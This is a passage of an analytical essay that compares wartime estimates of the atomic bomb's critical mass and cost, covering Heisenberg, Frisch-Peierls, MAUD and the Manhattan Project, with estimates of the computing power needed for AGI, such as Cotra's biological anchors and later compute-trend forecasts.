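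Meyer and Schwarz answer that Rose misread the ratio. It compares the neutrons that escape with those from the source at the centre, and Heisenberg used it to find the radius at which a steady state becomes impossible. They are clearly right about this, because the formula has no term for the size of an explosion. Without Rose's reading of the ratio, nothing in the 1939 report connects Heisenberg with the random walk. Hahn's figure of 50 kg and the army's of 10 to 100 kg also count against Rose's account. His claim that German thinking about bombs was confused is better supported, both by Müller's report and by the absence of fast neutrons from the army's technical chapters.

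Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, drew a different conclusion from the same transcripts. He argued in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945 and so had not worked on atomic bombs during the war. The lecture of 14 August strengthens the argument. In a passage reproduced in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Bethe wrote that Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried". It is hard to imagine anyone working seriously on a uranium bomb for years without finding out how much uranium it needed. Heisenberg's remark that he had never worked it out also supports Bethe's conclusion.

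Bethe's argument does not explain why Heisenberg never tried. Heisenberg may have disliked the idea of a bomb, had no interest in it, or assumed that nobody could make one. Bethe thought Heisenberg perhaps did not want to know. But if Heisenberg never tried because he assumed a bomb needed tons of uranium, Bethe and Rose could both be right.

Meyer and Schwarz reject that possibility. They argue that Heisenberg knew the critical mass was in kilograms and hid this at Farm Hall, because he hoped to trade German knowledge for concessions from the Allies and suspected that the British were listening. They add that he gave Hahn the random walk explanation only because Hahn, a chemist, needed a simple picture.

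This is hard to believe. When Diebner wondered a month earlier whether there were microphones in the house, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. If he was guarding a secret on 6 August, he had no good reason to give it away in a lecture in the same house eight days later. Both men also knew that the bomb had worked by the time he described the random walk to Hahn, so a simplified explanation that made it weigh tons would have helped nobody.

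Gottstein (2016) offers a simpler explanation in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*. On this account, Heisenberg made a rough estimate around 1942, never tried to calculate a precise value, and spent the next three years on reactors, cosmic rays and philosophy. By August 1945 he had forgotten the estimate, or at least could not recall it when the news of Hiroshima came. Gottstein worked for years at the institute Heisenberg directed and wrote partly to defend Heisenberg. Meyer thought it impossible for Heisenberg to forget the order of magnitude of such an important number.

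Of these explanations, Gottstein's fits the evidence best. It accounts for Hahn's 50 kg and for Heisenberg's failure to defend that figure, and it agrees with Heisenberg's statement that he had never worked it out. Meyer's objection would be strong if Heisenberg had derived the number, since people tend to remember results they worked hard to get, but he could much more easily have forgotten a guess about a material he never expected to see. Gottstein's account depends on Heisenberg being the source of the wartime figures, and the only good evidence for that is Hahn's remark.

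### Would a better figure have mattered?

By early 1942 Britain, the United States and Germany all had estimates in kilograms. The MAUD committee had reported 9 and 43 kg, and the American National Academy had given 2 to 100 kg. Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer estimated 5 kg in the same month as the German army's report. The German range was narrower than the Academy's and, unlike Breit and Oppenheimer's figure, included the true value.

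The German estimate was based on much less evidence than the British and American ones. The British and American committees had measurements, and their secret reports gave the cross sections they used, so an official who read them could see what would change the answer. According to Popp and colleagues, the German project did no work on uranium-235 with fast neutrons. A German official who read "10 to 100 kg" could not tell whether it was a result or a guess.

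Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme was the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The memorandum's figure was too small by a factor of 77, while the German one was about right, so on their view the memorandum mattered because of its argument, not its figure. Frisch and Peierls explained why a bomb was possible, roughly how it would behave and what remained to be measured. Nobody in Germany gave the authorities such an explanation, and the authorities didn't ask for one.

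Meyer and Schwarz think that even a crude estimate from Heisenberg in the winter of 1939–40 might have prompted the army to do more, though they admit that it might not have. This is the strongest case that the lack of a small estimate held Germany back, but it rests on Heisenberg not having done the calculation, rather than on his having done it and got an answer in tons.

The Germans' doubts did not depend on an estimate of tons. In October 1941 Heisenberg wrote to a friend that using atomic energy for large-scale destruction was "imagination run wild" (Gottstein's translation), at least for the near future. If Ardenne's story is true, Heisenberg told him eight weeks later that a few kilograms would be enough. The two statements are compatible, because nobody in Germany knew how to separate even one kilogram of uranium-235. In GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among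 German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the chemist Paul Harteck says that Germany could never have employed 56,000 workers on the task, and Heisenberg tells Hahn that "the whole thing is the method of separating isotopes". Bohr had raised the same objection in 1939. Popp and colleagues judge that Heisenberg was entirely correct to conclude that Germany could not make a uranium bomb during the war.

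## Did the smaller figure make the bomb easy to build?

The smaller figure made the bomb possible to build, but not easy. An aircraft could carry a bomb that needed only kilograms of uranium-235, which was enough to interest the British and American governments. But Heisenberg's remark that the whole thing was the method of separating isotopes was as true for the Allies as for Germany. The Allies still had to separate those kilograms, and the estimated cost kept rising as engineers learned more about the process.

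British and American planners usually assumed a plant that would produce 1 kg of uranium-235 a day. Such a plant would need 27 years to produce ten tonnes, 46 days to produce 46 kg and 14 hours to produce 600 grams. Cutting the requirement from ten tonnes to 46 kg made a hopeless wartime project conceivable. The difference between 46 kg and 600 grams mattered much less, because the plant would take years to build.

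### From Birmingham to Washington

In March 1940 Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who a year earlier had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to one. Tizard asked George Thomson, who had only just given up on natural uranium, to form a committee. It first met on 10 April and later took the name MAUD.

Tizard remained sceptical and told the War Cabinet there was very little chance of anything of real military significance (Lee 2022, *Crucial?*). But the research to find out was cheap. When the government began paying for it that autumn, its first contracts with four universities came to £7,500.

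By July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee was recommending a bomb, which it expected a modern bomber to carry easily. Einstein had imagined one that would have to travel by boat. A draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, a few days after the National Academy of Sciences had sent Bush a disappointing report of its own. According to the official history on Atomic Archive, the British report helped the American effort "turn the corner". It contained specific plans, and Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all respected the scientists behind it.

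The findings alone had not been enough to get the Americans to act. Americans had been in touch with the committee since the autumn of 1940, and the British had sent its minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee. When nobody replied, Oliphant flew over in late August 1941 and found that Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. He then lobbied the Americans in person. In September Conant, who had wanted to put off work on uranium until after the war, changed his mind. The Nuclear Museum quotes his warning that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got".

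Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research and development, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Arthur Compton's committee at the National Academy confirmed the main British conclusions on 6 November, and Bush forwarded its report on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

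### How much credit does the memorandum deserve?

The documents leave little doubt that the memorandum triggered the British programme. Cameron Reed, writing for the American Nuclear Society, says it did, and ranks its influence with that of Einstein's letter. Pearson goes further, crediting its conclusion that 0.6 kg could be enough with opening the way to nuclear weapons.

Its influence on the United States was indirect. Bush and Roosevelt acted on the MAUD report, which proposed a bomb with 11 kg of uranium-235, not one pound. Historians disagree about how much Britain contributed overall. Lee contrasts the British claim to have "invented" the bomb with an American official history that called the British contribution "in no sense vital". She thinks the British have tended to exaggerate their part in joint efforts, while the Americans have tended to play it down.

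Pearl Harbor is the main other explanation for the American decision. The Nuclear Museum calls large-scale work a foregone conclusion after the attack. The dates suggest that the British report and the attack both mattered. Mainly because of the report, Bush had asked for the new Academy study, briefed the president and got permission to discuss construction with the army before the United States entered the war. But he still had no authority to build anything, and the department's history says that by the spring of 1942 the project had gone from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time.

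Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, thought the Manhattan Project would have started months later without MAUD. That estimate seems fair, and a delay of months is large given that the first bombs were ready only weeks before Japan surrendered.

### What separation was expected to cost

Frisch and Peierls thought that separation would take several months in the most favourable circumstances. They also warned that a German plant might be hard to detect, because it "need not be of such a size as to attract attention". They greatly underestimated both the time and the size of plant needed, and they gave no figure for the cost.

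Franz Simon, who led the MAUD committee's work at Oxford, made the first serious estimate in December 1940. He estimated that a plant producing 1 kg a day would cost about £4 million and need 1,200 workers to run it. In its report, the committee raised the cost to £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate, and called it a "very large expenditure". Imperial Chemical Industries thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee did not expect the plant's chemical engineering to be unduly difficult.

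The American National Academy of Sciences was more cautious. In November 1941, its committee put the cost of the separation plant at $50–100 million and the other costs of producing bombs at about $30 million, but called these only the roughest estimates. It expected bombs in significant numbers within three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

Even so, nobody expected the project to cost as much as $100 million in total when General Leslie Groves was given it in September 1942, according to a passage of his memoirs quoted in *It was much less than our total over-all spending*. The army construction he was already supervising cost much more than that in a normal week.

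Three months later, Bush's estimate was $400 million. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) now put a single plant producing 1 kg of uranium-235 a day at $150 million. He added that nobody could estimate the total even approximately, because too many factors were completely unknown. The final cost was about five times his $400 million estimate, as *Origins of the nuclear black budget* (2011) points out.

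Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down the $1.89 billion spent on the project by the end of 1945. The three plants that separated uranium cost just over $1 billion, including about $770 million for construction. The plutonium works at Hanford cost another $390 million. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked on the bomb itself, accounted for 4% of the total. Malone (2025), in *20 Little-Known Facts About the $2 Billion Manhattan Project*, says the workforce peaked at over 129,000.

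| Date | Estimate by | What it covers | Cost | When expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | separation | "certainly not prohibitive" | several months at best |
| December 1940 | Simon | plant for 1 kg a day | £4 million ($16 million) | 12 to 18 months to build |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | plant for 1 kg a day | £5 million ($20 million) | end of 1943 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | separation plant | $50–100 million | late 1944 to late 1945 |
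| December 1942 | Bush | plant for 1 kg a day | $150 million | good chance by mid-1945 |
| December 1942 | Bush | whole programme | $400 million | good chance by mid-1945 |
| Outcome | Wellerstein | building the three uranium plants | $770 million | summer 1945 |
| Outcome | Wellerstein | whole project, with plutonium | $1,890 million | summer 1945 |

The uranium plants cost nearly 40 times as much to build as the MAUD committee had expected, and about 8 to 15 times as much as the Academy had. Wartime inflation explains very little of the difference. The forecasts of how long the work would take were much better. MAUD's date was about a year and a half too early, and the Academy's estimate of three or four years was right. In wartime a government can often make up lost time by spending more, and the Americans did this by building several kinds of plant at once instead of waiting to see which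 worked best.

### One input and the whole project

Bush's report gives some support for attributing the rising cost to the rising critical mass. The amount of material planned for each bomb rose from 5–10 kg in June 1942 to 15–25 kg in December, which Bush said "greatly increases the cost of the program". If each bomb needs more uranium, a country that wants a steady supply of bombs needs bigger plants. Bush also attributed the rising cost to the number of production methods still in use. In June he had hoped to narrow four methods down to one or two within six months, but by December he still had three.

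The critical mass can't explain most of the increase, though. The estimates by Simon, MAUD and Bush were all for a plant producing 1 kg a day, so the amount of uranium in a bomb does not affect them. The estimated cost of that plant still rose from about $16 million to $150 million in two years, because engineers had found out how hard it was to make uranium-235.

The Academy's figures also suggest that cost is much less sensitive than mass to an error in the cross section. In one of its rough costings, a plant producing 1 kg a day cost $27 million and one producing 10 kg a day cost $80 million. So if a bomb needed ten times more uranium, producing bombs at the same rate would cost about three times as much. MAUD's 11 kg was too low by less than a factor of ten on any reasonable measure. By this rule, the error accounts for at most a factor of three in a nearly forty-fold overrun, and the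 remaining factor of 13 or so must have other causes. The rule rests on a preliminary costing from 1941, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion.

The critical mass determined only how much uranium-235 a government needed. The government still had to work out what each kilogram would cost, how long a plant would take to build, and whether the country could spare the engineers. A small critical mass therefore didn't show that a bomb was feasible, although a large enough one would have ruled it out regardless of those other factors.

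Britain best illustrates how hard the bomb remained to build. In 1941 it had some of the world's best estimates of the critical mass, a detailed plan and the physicists to carry it out, but it didn't build a separation plant during the war. Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* says the British realised early on that they would have to rely on American industry for the expensive work. *The atomic bomb* also gives German bombing and the strain on British finances as reasons. By December 1942, according to Bush, the British did not intend to build a full-scale plant at home even if their small trial unit worked, partly because they were short of men and materials.

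Wellerstein makes a similar argument about Germany. He thinks Germany's failure to come close to industrial production matters far more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. This fits the fact that the German army's estimate of 10 to 100 kg was about right, yet Germany didn't build a bomb.

The Americans ran into the same bottleneck even after spending the money. According to *The atomic bomb*, only about 64 kg of enriched uranium was available for the uranium bomb by the summer of 1945, which left none for a test.

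### Was Bohr right?

Bohr said that separating uranium isotopes would take a country's whole industry. If he meant that nobody could build a bomb, he was wrong, because the uranium plants were running by 1945.

Bohr's prediction was much closer as a description of the effort. Wellerstein repeats a story that Bohr, after visiting Los Alamos, told the physicist Edward Teller that the Americans had turned the country into a factory, just as he had predicted. Most of the money went on building a system of production rather than on a few individual bombs. The largest uranium plant alone cost over $500 million, more than Bush had expected to spend on the entire programme.

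Taken literally, the remark exaggerated by a factor of a hundred or more. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project at $20 billion up to August 1945 and the whole American war at about $3.3 trillion, both in 1996 dollars, so the bomb took about 0.6% of what the war cost. The project's workforce was about one American in a thousand. Wellerstein cites records found by Reed that put the uranium plants' share of the country's electricity at about 0.9%, and he thinks the popular figure of a seventh is too high.

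These percentages are small because the American economy was so large. Britain had about a third of America's population and was already fully at war, so the same project would have taken a far larger share of its resources. Bohr's remark was a fairly good reason for Britain or Germany not to try, but he made it about the United States, the one country that turned out to be able to afford the project.

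Without an estimate of the critical mass, Bohr also correctly saw that separating the isotopes would be the main obstacle. Although Frisch and Peierls knew far more about the bomb, he was much closer to the truth about the factory it would require.

### Did the mistake help?

The 0.6 kg figure made the project look cheaper than it was, which may have helped to get it started. If Frisch and Peierls had used Merle Tuve's measured cross section, they would have calculated a critical mass of nine tonnes and would probably never have written the memorandum.

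But nine tonnes was wrong too, and most of the evidence suggests that the true figure of 46 kg would have been about as persuasive as Frisch and Peierls's 600 grams. Physicists who expected an answer in tons would have found 46 kg almost as surprising, and an aircraft could still have carried it. Tizard saw the one-pound figure and still thought a bomb very unlikely. Mark Chadwick recounts that James Chadwick realised the figure must be too small and went to work on the problem anyway. The MAUD committee recommended a bomb after raising the likely critical mass to 9 kg and allowing for 43 kg, and the Academy did so while allowing for 100 kg.

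Officials also stuck with the project when the estimate rose. At the end of 1942 Bush told them that the critical amount had risen to about 15 kg and that the cost had increased with it. In the same report he asked for another $315 million. His advisers put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at all at 95% or higher. By then the exact critical mass was one of many uncertainties, and it was not the one with the largest effect on cost.

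So if the mistake helped, it was probably in the spring of 1940, when the striking number may have led busy people to read a memorandum by two refugees. Nobody seems to have found a document in which an official says he was persuaded by the estimate of one pound and would not have been by an estimate of fifty. According to Lee, the memorandum also succeeded because a politician could understand it, unlike the material Roosevelt had received six months earlier.

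The low cost estimates are more likely to have been a useful mistake. In October 1941 the United States was still at peace, and Roosevelt was deciding whether to explore a project that the British thought needed a $20 million plant. He might not have agreed if the estimate had been $2 billion. By the time anyone knew the real cost, the country was at war and had already spent a great deal. But Conant had warned before that October meeting that the work would take everything they had, and Roosevelt, without yet knowing the sum, said he could find a way to pay for it.

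Cost could have stopped the project. It stopped Britain from building its own plant, and Bush warned in December 1942 that without the highest priority for materials and equipment, the project might be delayed so long that it would be inadvisable to continue it for use in the war.

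## How is the computing power needed for AGI estimated, and how have the estimates moved?

Researchers have estimated the computing power needed for AGI either from the human brain or from the trend in what existing AI can do. The best-known estimate, from 2020, used the brain. Its central figure was about 3 × 10^34 arithmetic operations, with a plausible range of 10^28 to 10^41. As with uranium in 1939, the aim was to work out how much of an ingredient would be enough for something nobody had built. Forecasters now expect AGI about twenty years earlier than they did then, mostly without changing the central figure, because they have revised their estimates of how fast computing power grows and how efficiently researchers can use it.

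### Training, running and effective compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the amount of calculation, and FLOP per second measures its speed.

Today's AI models are enormous formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means running the formula on a lot of data and adjusting the parameters to improve the results. Running the model afterwards only requires evaluating the formula. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and each is used in about one multiplication and one addition for every piece of text (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. Running it therefore takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per piece. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion pieces, and training takes about three times as much computation per piece because the computer also has to work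 out how to change each parameter. Training therefore took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a trillion times the computation needed to run the model on one piece of text.

A company pays for training once but pays running costs for every copy it uses. An estimate for AGI therefore has to specify whether it covers the cost of training the system or of running it.

Algorithmic progress makes estimates from different years harder to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes physical FLOP, the operations a computer performs, from effective FLOP, the operations it would have needed for the same performance if algorithms had not improved. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for some ability, the same machines supply twice as much effective compute. Forecasters can describe this as a growing supply of effective compute with a fixed requirement, or as a physical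 compute requirement that falls each year. The arithmetic is the same, but the two are easy to confuse when comparing forecasts.

### Six anchors in biology

The 2020 estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is about impact rather than ability, so it does not quite match AGI, though most later forecasters treat the two as the same. All her figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

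Three of her six estimates start from the brain's speed, which she put at about 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so her model needs 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", a second of thought at human speed. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, so she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, a little below the number of synapses in a brain. Drawing on experiments with existing networks, she assumed that the data needed for training grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of parameters.

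The remaining input is the horizon length. Epoch AI explains it as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. If it has to learn how to pick up a new profession, it might take months of experience to produce a single useful lesson. The calculation is

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

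Cotra's medium horizon has a middle value of 8.8 hours, or about 3 × 10^4 seconds, and a median requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which implies about 10^14 data points. Keeping that number and changing only the horizon gives about 3 × 10^31 FLOP at 32 seconds and 3 × 10^37 at one year. Her own medians for the short and long horizons, which come from full probability distributions, are 10^31 and 10^38. So nearly all of the seven orders of magnitude between them come from the horizon length, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

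Her other three anchors work differently:

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, years per data point | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
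| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, minutes to days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, hours to decades per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure involves the most judgement. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP, about three times what GPT-3 took to train. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10^27, partly because AI learns from far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She then used the absence of transformative AI as evidence against low values. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and companies could have afforded much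 more. If a slightly larger run would have transformed the economy, she argued, somebody would have paid for it. She ruled out values below 10^23 and gave less weight to those up to 10^27, which raised the lifetime median to 10^28.

Accounts of the evolution anchor disagree on its size. Cotra's report multiplies about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP per second for each, roughly the output of a nematode worm, which gives 10^41 FLOP. Blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) gives 10^45. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) confirms 10^41 and lists 10^45 as a separate estimate by Ege Erdil, of how much computation the sunlight reaching the Earth could have powered at the physical limit of efficiency. Alexander may have mixed the two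 up. When Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the energy efficiency of the human brain or body, they got between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure.

The extreme anchors matter less than they seem to. The weights, added from the top of the table, total 35% through the genome anchor and 65% through the medium horizon, so the median of the distribution lies in the medium-horizon range. Alexander found that dropping all the anchors except the medium horizon barely changes the forecast.

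### How little might it take to run one?

The oldest forecasts of this kind considered only the computing power needed to run an AGI. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each estimated the brain's operations per second and asked when computers would match them. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 1999 Kurzweil settled on 2029, and from 2001 Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look far more plausible now than they did to most people at the time.

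A lower estimate is 10^14 FLOP per second, a hundredth of Cotra's 10^16. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its neurons. Each passes on a signal perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the brain handles between 10^13 and 10^14 signals a second. If a program can reproduce the useful effect of each signal with about one operation, 10^14 FLOP per second is enough. A single high-end gaming graphics card, sold since 2022, can perform about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

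The third step is the doubtful one. The case for it is that a program needs to carry out the brain's method, not imitate its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. Some of what a neuron does may likewise be biological machinery that a programmer could leave out.

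One main objection is that learning may need much more computation than passing signals along, since synapses also change over time in complicated ways. Allowing 1,000 operations per synapse per second raises the total to 10^17. The other is that graphics chips are fast at multiplying large, full tables of numbers, while most of the brain's connections are idle at any moment. A chip that copied the brain's layout would spend most of its time multiplying by zero or waiting for data from memory. Someone who understood the brain's method might find a layout that suits chips better, but nobody understands it well enough to check. The range for running an AGI therefore spans at least 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

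Even if the figure of 10^14 FLOP per second is correct, we can't infer much from it about when AGI will arrive, because it assumes that somebody already knows how to build an AGI and has spent years making it efficient. If such a system also learned as quickly as a person, training it for a billion seconds (about 32 years) would take 10^23 FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. On that view, the computing power has been available since 2020, and the algorithm is missing. Cotra saw the absence of AGI as a reason to think that small training runs were not enough. Someone who accepts the low figure would reply that nobody has found the right method yet, and the evidence so far fits both explanations.

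### How the 2020 forecast fared

Cotra estimated a date by comparing the requirement with the training compute she expected people to be able to afford. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, with a median about ten years earlier than hers.

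In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against measurements from Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten uses this comparison to explain what went wrong with both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold, coincidentally the same figure, and better algorithms multiplied that by 3.0, when Cotra and Davidson had expected about 1.3.

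Cotra and Davidson expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year (the forecast of 3.6 divided by 1.3), so they were too low on both algorithms and physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the yearly error and physical compute for the rest.

A simple calculation shows what this does to the date. From GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 is exactly eleven orders of magnitude. If growth starts in 2020 and never slows, effective compute covers that distance as follows:

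| Growth assumed | Effective compute per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | × 3.6 | 2040 |
| Only physical compute corrected | × 4.7 | 2036 |
| Only algorithms corrected | × 8.3 | 2032 |
| Both corrected | × 10.7 | 2031 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2040, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs took a noticeable share of the economy. But the pattern agrees with Alexander's conclusion that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. When Crox put all the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 instead of 2043. The AI Futures Project reports the same shift as going from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

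### How fast does the required compute fall?

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They retrained newer networks until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012, and found that by 2019 this took 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. Cotra thought this rate probably overstated progress on a much broader task, where researchers cannot aim directly at a benchmark, so she used halving times of two to three and a half years.

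She therefore made two errors: she relied on a source whose rate was well below the 3.0-fold a year that Epoch AI later measured, and she then lowered that rate further. The source accounts for about two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, while plenty remained at the frontier. The measured speed of progress can differ tenfold depending on the task's difficulty.

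She also limited how far the requirement could fall, allowing a thousandfold improvement over the whole century for the medium horizon. At 3.0-fold a year, researchers would reach that limit in a little over six years, in 2026.

Language models have since provided better evidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, close to the 3.0 in Crox's comparison. But the 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Cotra's 1.3 falls just outside this range, so it was probably too low, though the evidence for threefold rather than twofold or fivefold improvement is not strong. If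 algorithms improve twofold a year and physical compute grows 3.6-fold, the table's last date moves from 2031 to 2033.

A fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score may also not carry over to AGI. Ho et al. measured how well models predict text. Nobody can measure how much the compute needed to train an AGI has fallen, because no AGI exists to retrain with less compute.

### How large are the largest training runs?

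The largest training runs of late 2026 probably used between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. This range comes from trends, not from company disclosures. Epoch AI had projected about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run of 2025, and another year of 3.6-fold growth brings that to about 3 × 10^26. Applying the same growth rate to GPT-3's compute for the six and a half years from mid-2020 gives a little over 10^27.

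None of the anchors' medians is that low, but they all assume 2020's algorithms, so they should be compared with effective compute. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, effective compute has reached about 10^30 FLOP. This is a hundred times the lifetime anchor, about a tenth of the short-horizon anchor and more than four orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Anyone who put significant weight on the lifetime anchor should have lowered that weight by now, but the other five anchors remain possible.

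In an older projection, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electric power likely to be the first limit and chip production the next.

### Do the anchors measure anything relevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, raised a more basic objection soon after the report, and correcting the growth rates does not answer it. He did not trust the anchors at all. A computer need not use its operations the way a brain or an evolving population does, so counting operations in biology may not show how many a program needs. He also expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, much as aircraft went from impossible in 1900 to ordinary in 1920. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, people would have decades to find a better one.

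Yudkowsky's conclusion that AGI would probably come well before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's median estimate, but his main reason for it has not held up, at least in Alexander's view. Progress has come largely from scaling up deep learning, the method Cotra bet on, and has followed fairly smooth trends.

This is less clear than Alexander suggests. Since 2024, companies have improved their models partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, but abilities kept improving quickly. Alexander treats this as a bend in one trend, but it could also be a small version of what Yudkowsky predicted, since computing for longer before answering is a way to improve ability that the 2020 forecasting model left out.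 The company pays for the extra computation every time somebody uses the model, so it is not a free replacement for training.

The case for rough estimates like Cotra's is that errors tend to cancel. If five factors are each off by about a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of less than five. That only works when the estimator roughly knows each factor, and Cotra's horizon length could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. Averaging over several anchors helps only if some of them measure something relevant. The hardest part to defend is the nematodes, which supply most of the computation in the evolution anchor. It is difficult to see why the number of worms alive at once should affect how hard it is to train an AI. Cotra acknowledged that such populations were probably far larger than an efficient search for intelligence would need,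 and she used the anchor mainly as a generous upper limit.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as useful for setting limits on the date of AGI, even if it could not identify the year. It gave a good reason in 2020 to take AGI this century seriously, when many people did not. It was much worse as a limit on how soon AGI could arrive, since according to Alexander it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed the cause by 2022. Cotra used wide distributions for the compute requirement but single values for the growth rates, so her forecast looked more certain than it was.

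Alexander uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to judge which horizon is right. METR measures how long a task models can complete, in human working time. Alexander notes that by February 2026 this had passed seconds and minutes and was approaching a day. He concludes that this rules out the seconds anchor and that AGI is unlikely to need a horizon of years. He considers hours to days the most plausible anchor. He also reports a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement.

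But METR's horizon is the length of task a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of experience it takes to produce one useful lesson in training. Companies train their models largely by having them predict the next piece of text, which has about the shortest horizon possible in Cotra's sense. If those models can then do a day's work, skills learned over seconds seem to carry over to much longer tasks. Cotra based her short-horizon anchor on that possibility, so METR's results arguably support that anchor. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies now also train models on long tasks, and a day's programming is still far from everything people do.

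### Estimates from what AI can already do

By late 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that had published the scenario *AI 2027* that April, thought existing AI was better evidence than the brain. The group asks when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming, so that the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI. This is a narrower target than AGI, but the group expects AI research to speed up greatly once companies reach it.

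The forecasters fit a trend relating METR's task lengths to effective compute, choose the task length that would amount to an Automated Coder, and find the effective compute at which the trend reaches that length. They therefore estimate the requirement by extrapolating this trend rather than by deriving a number of FLOP from biology.

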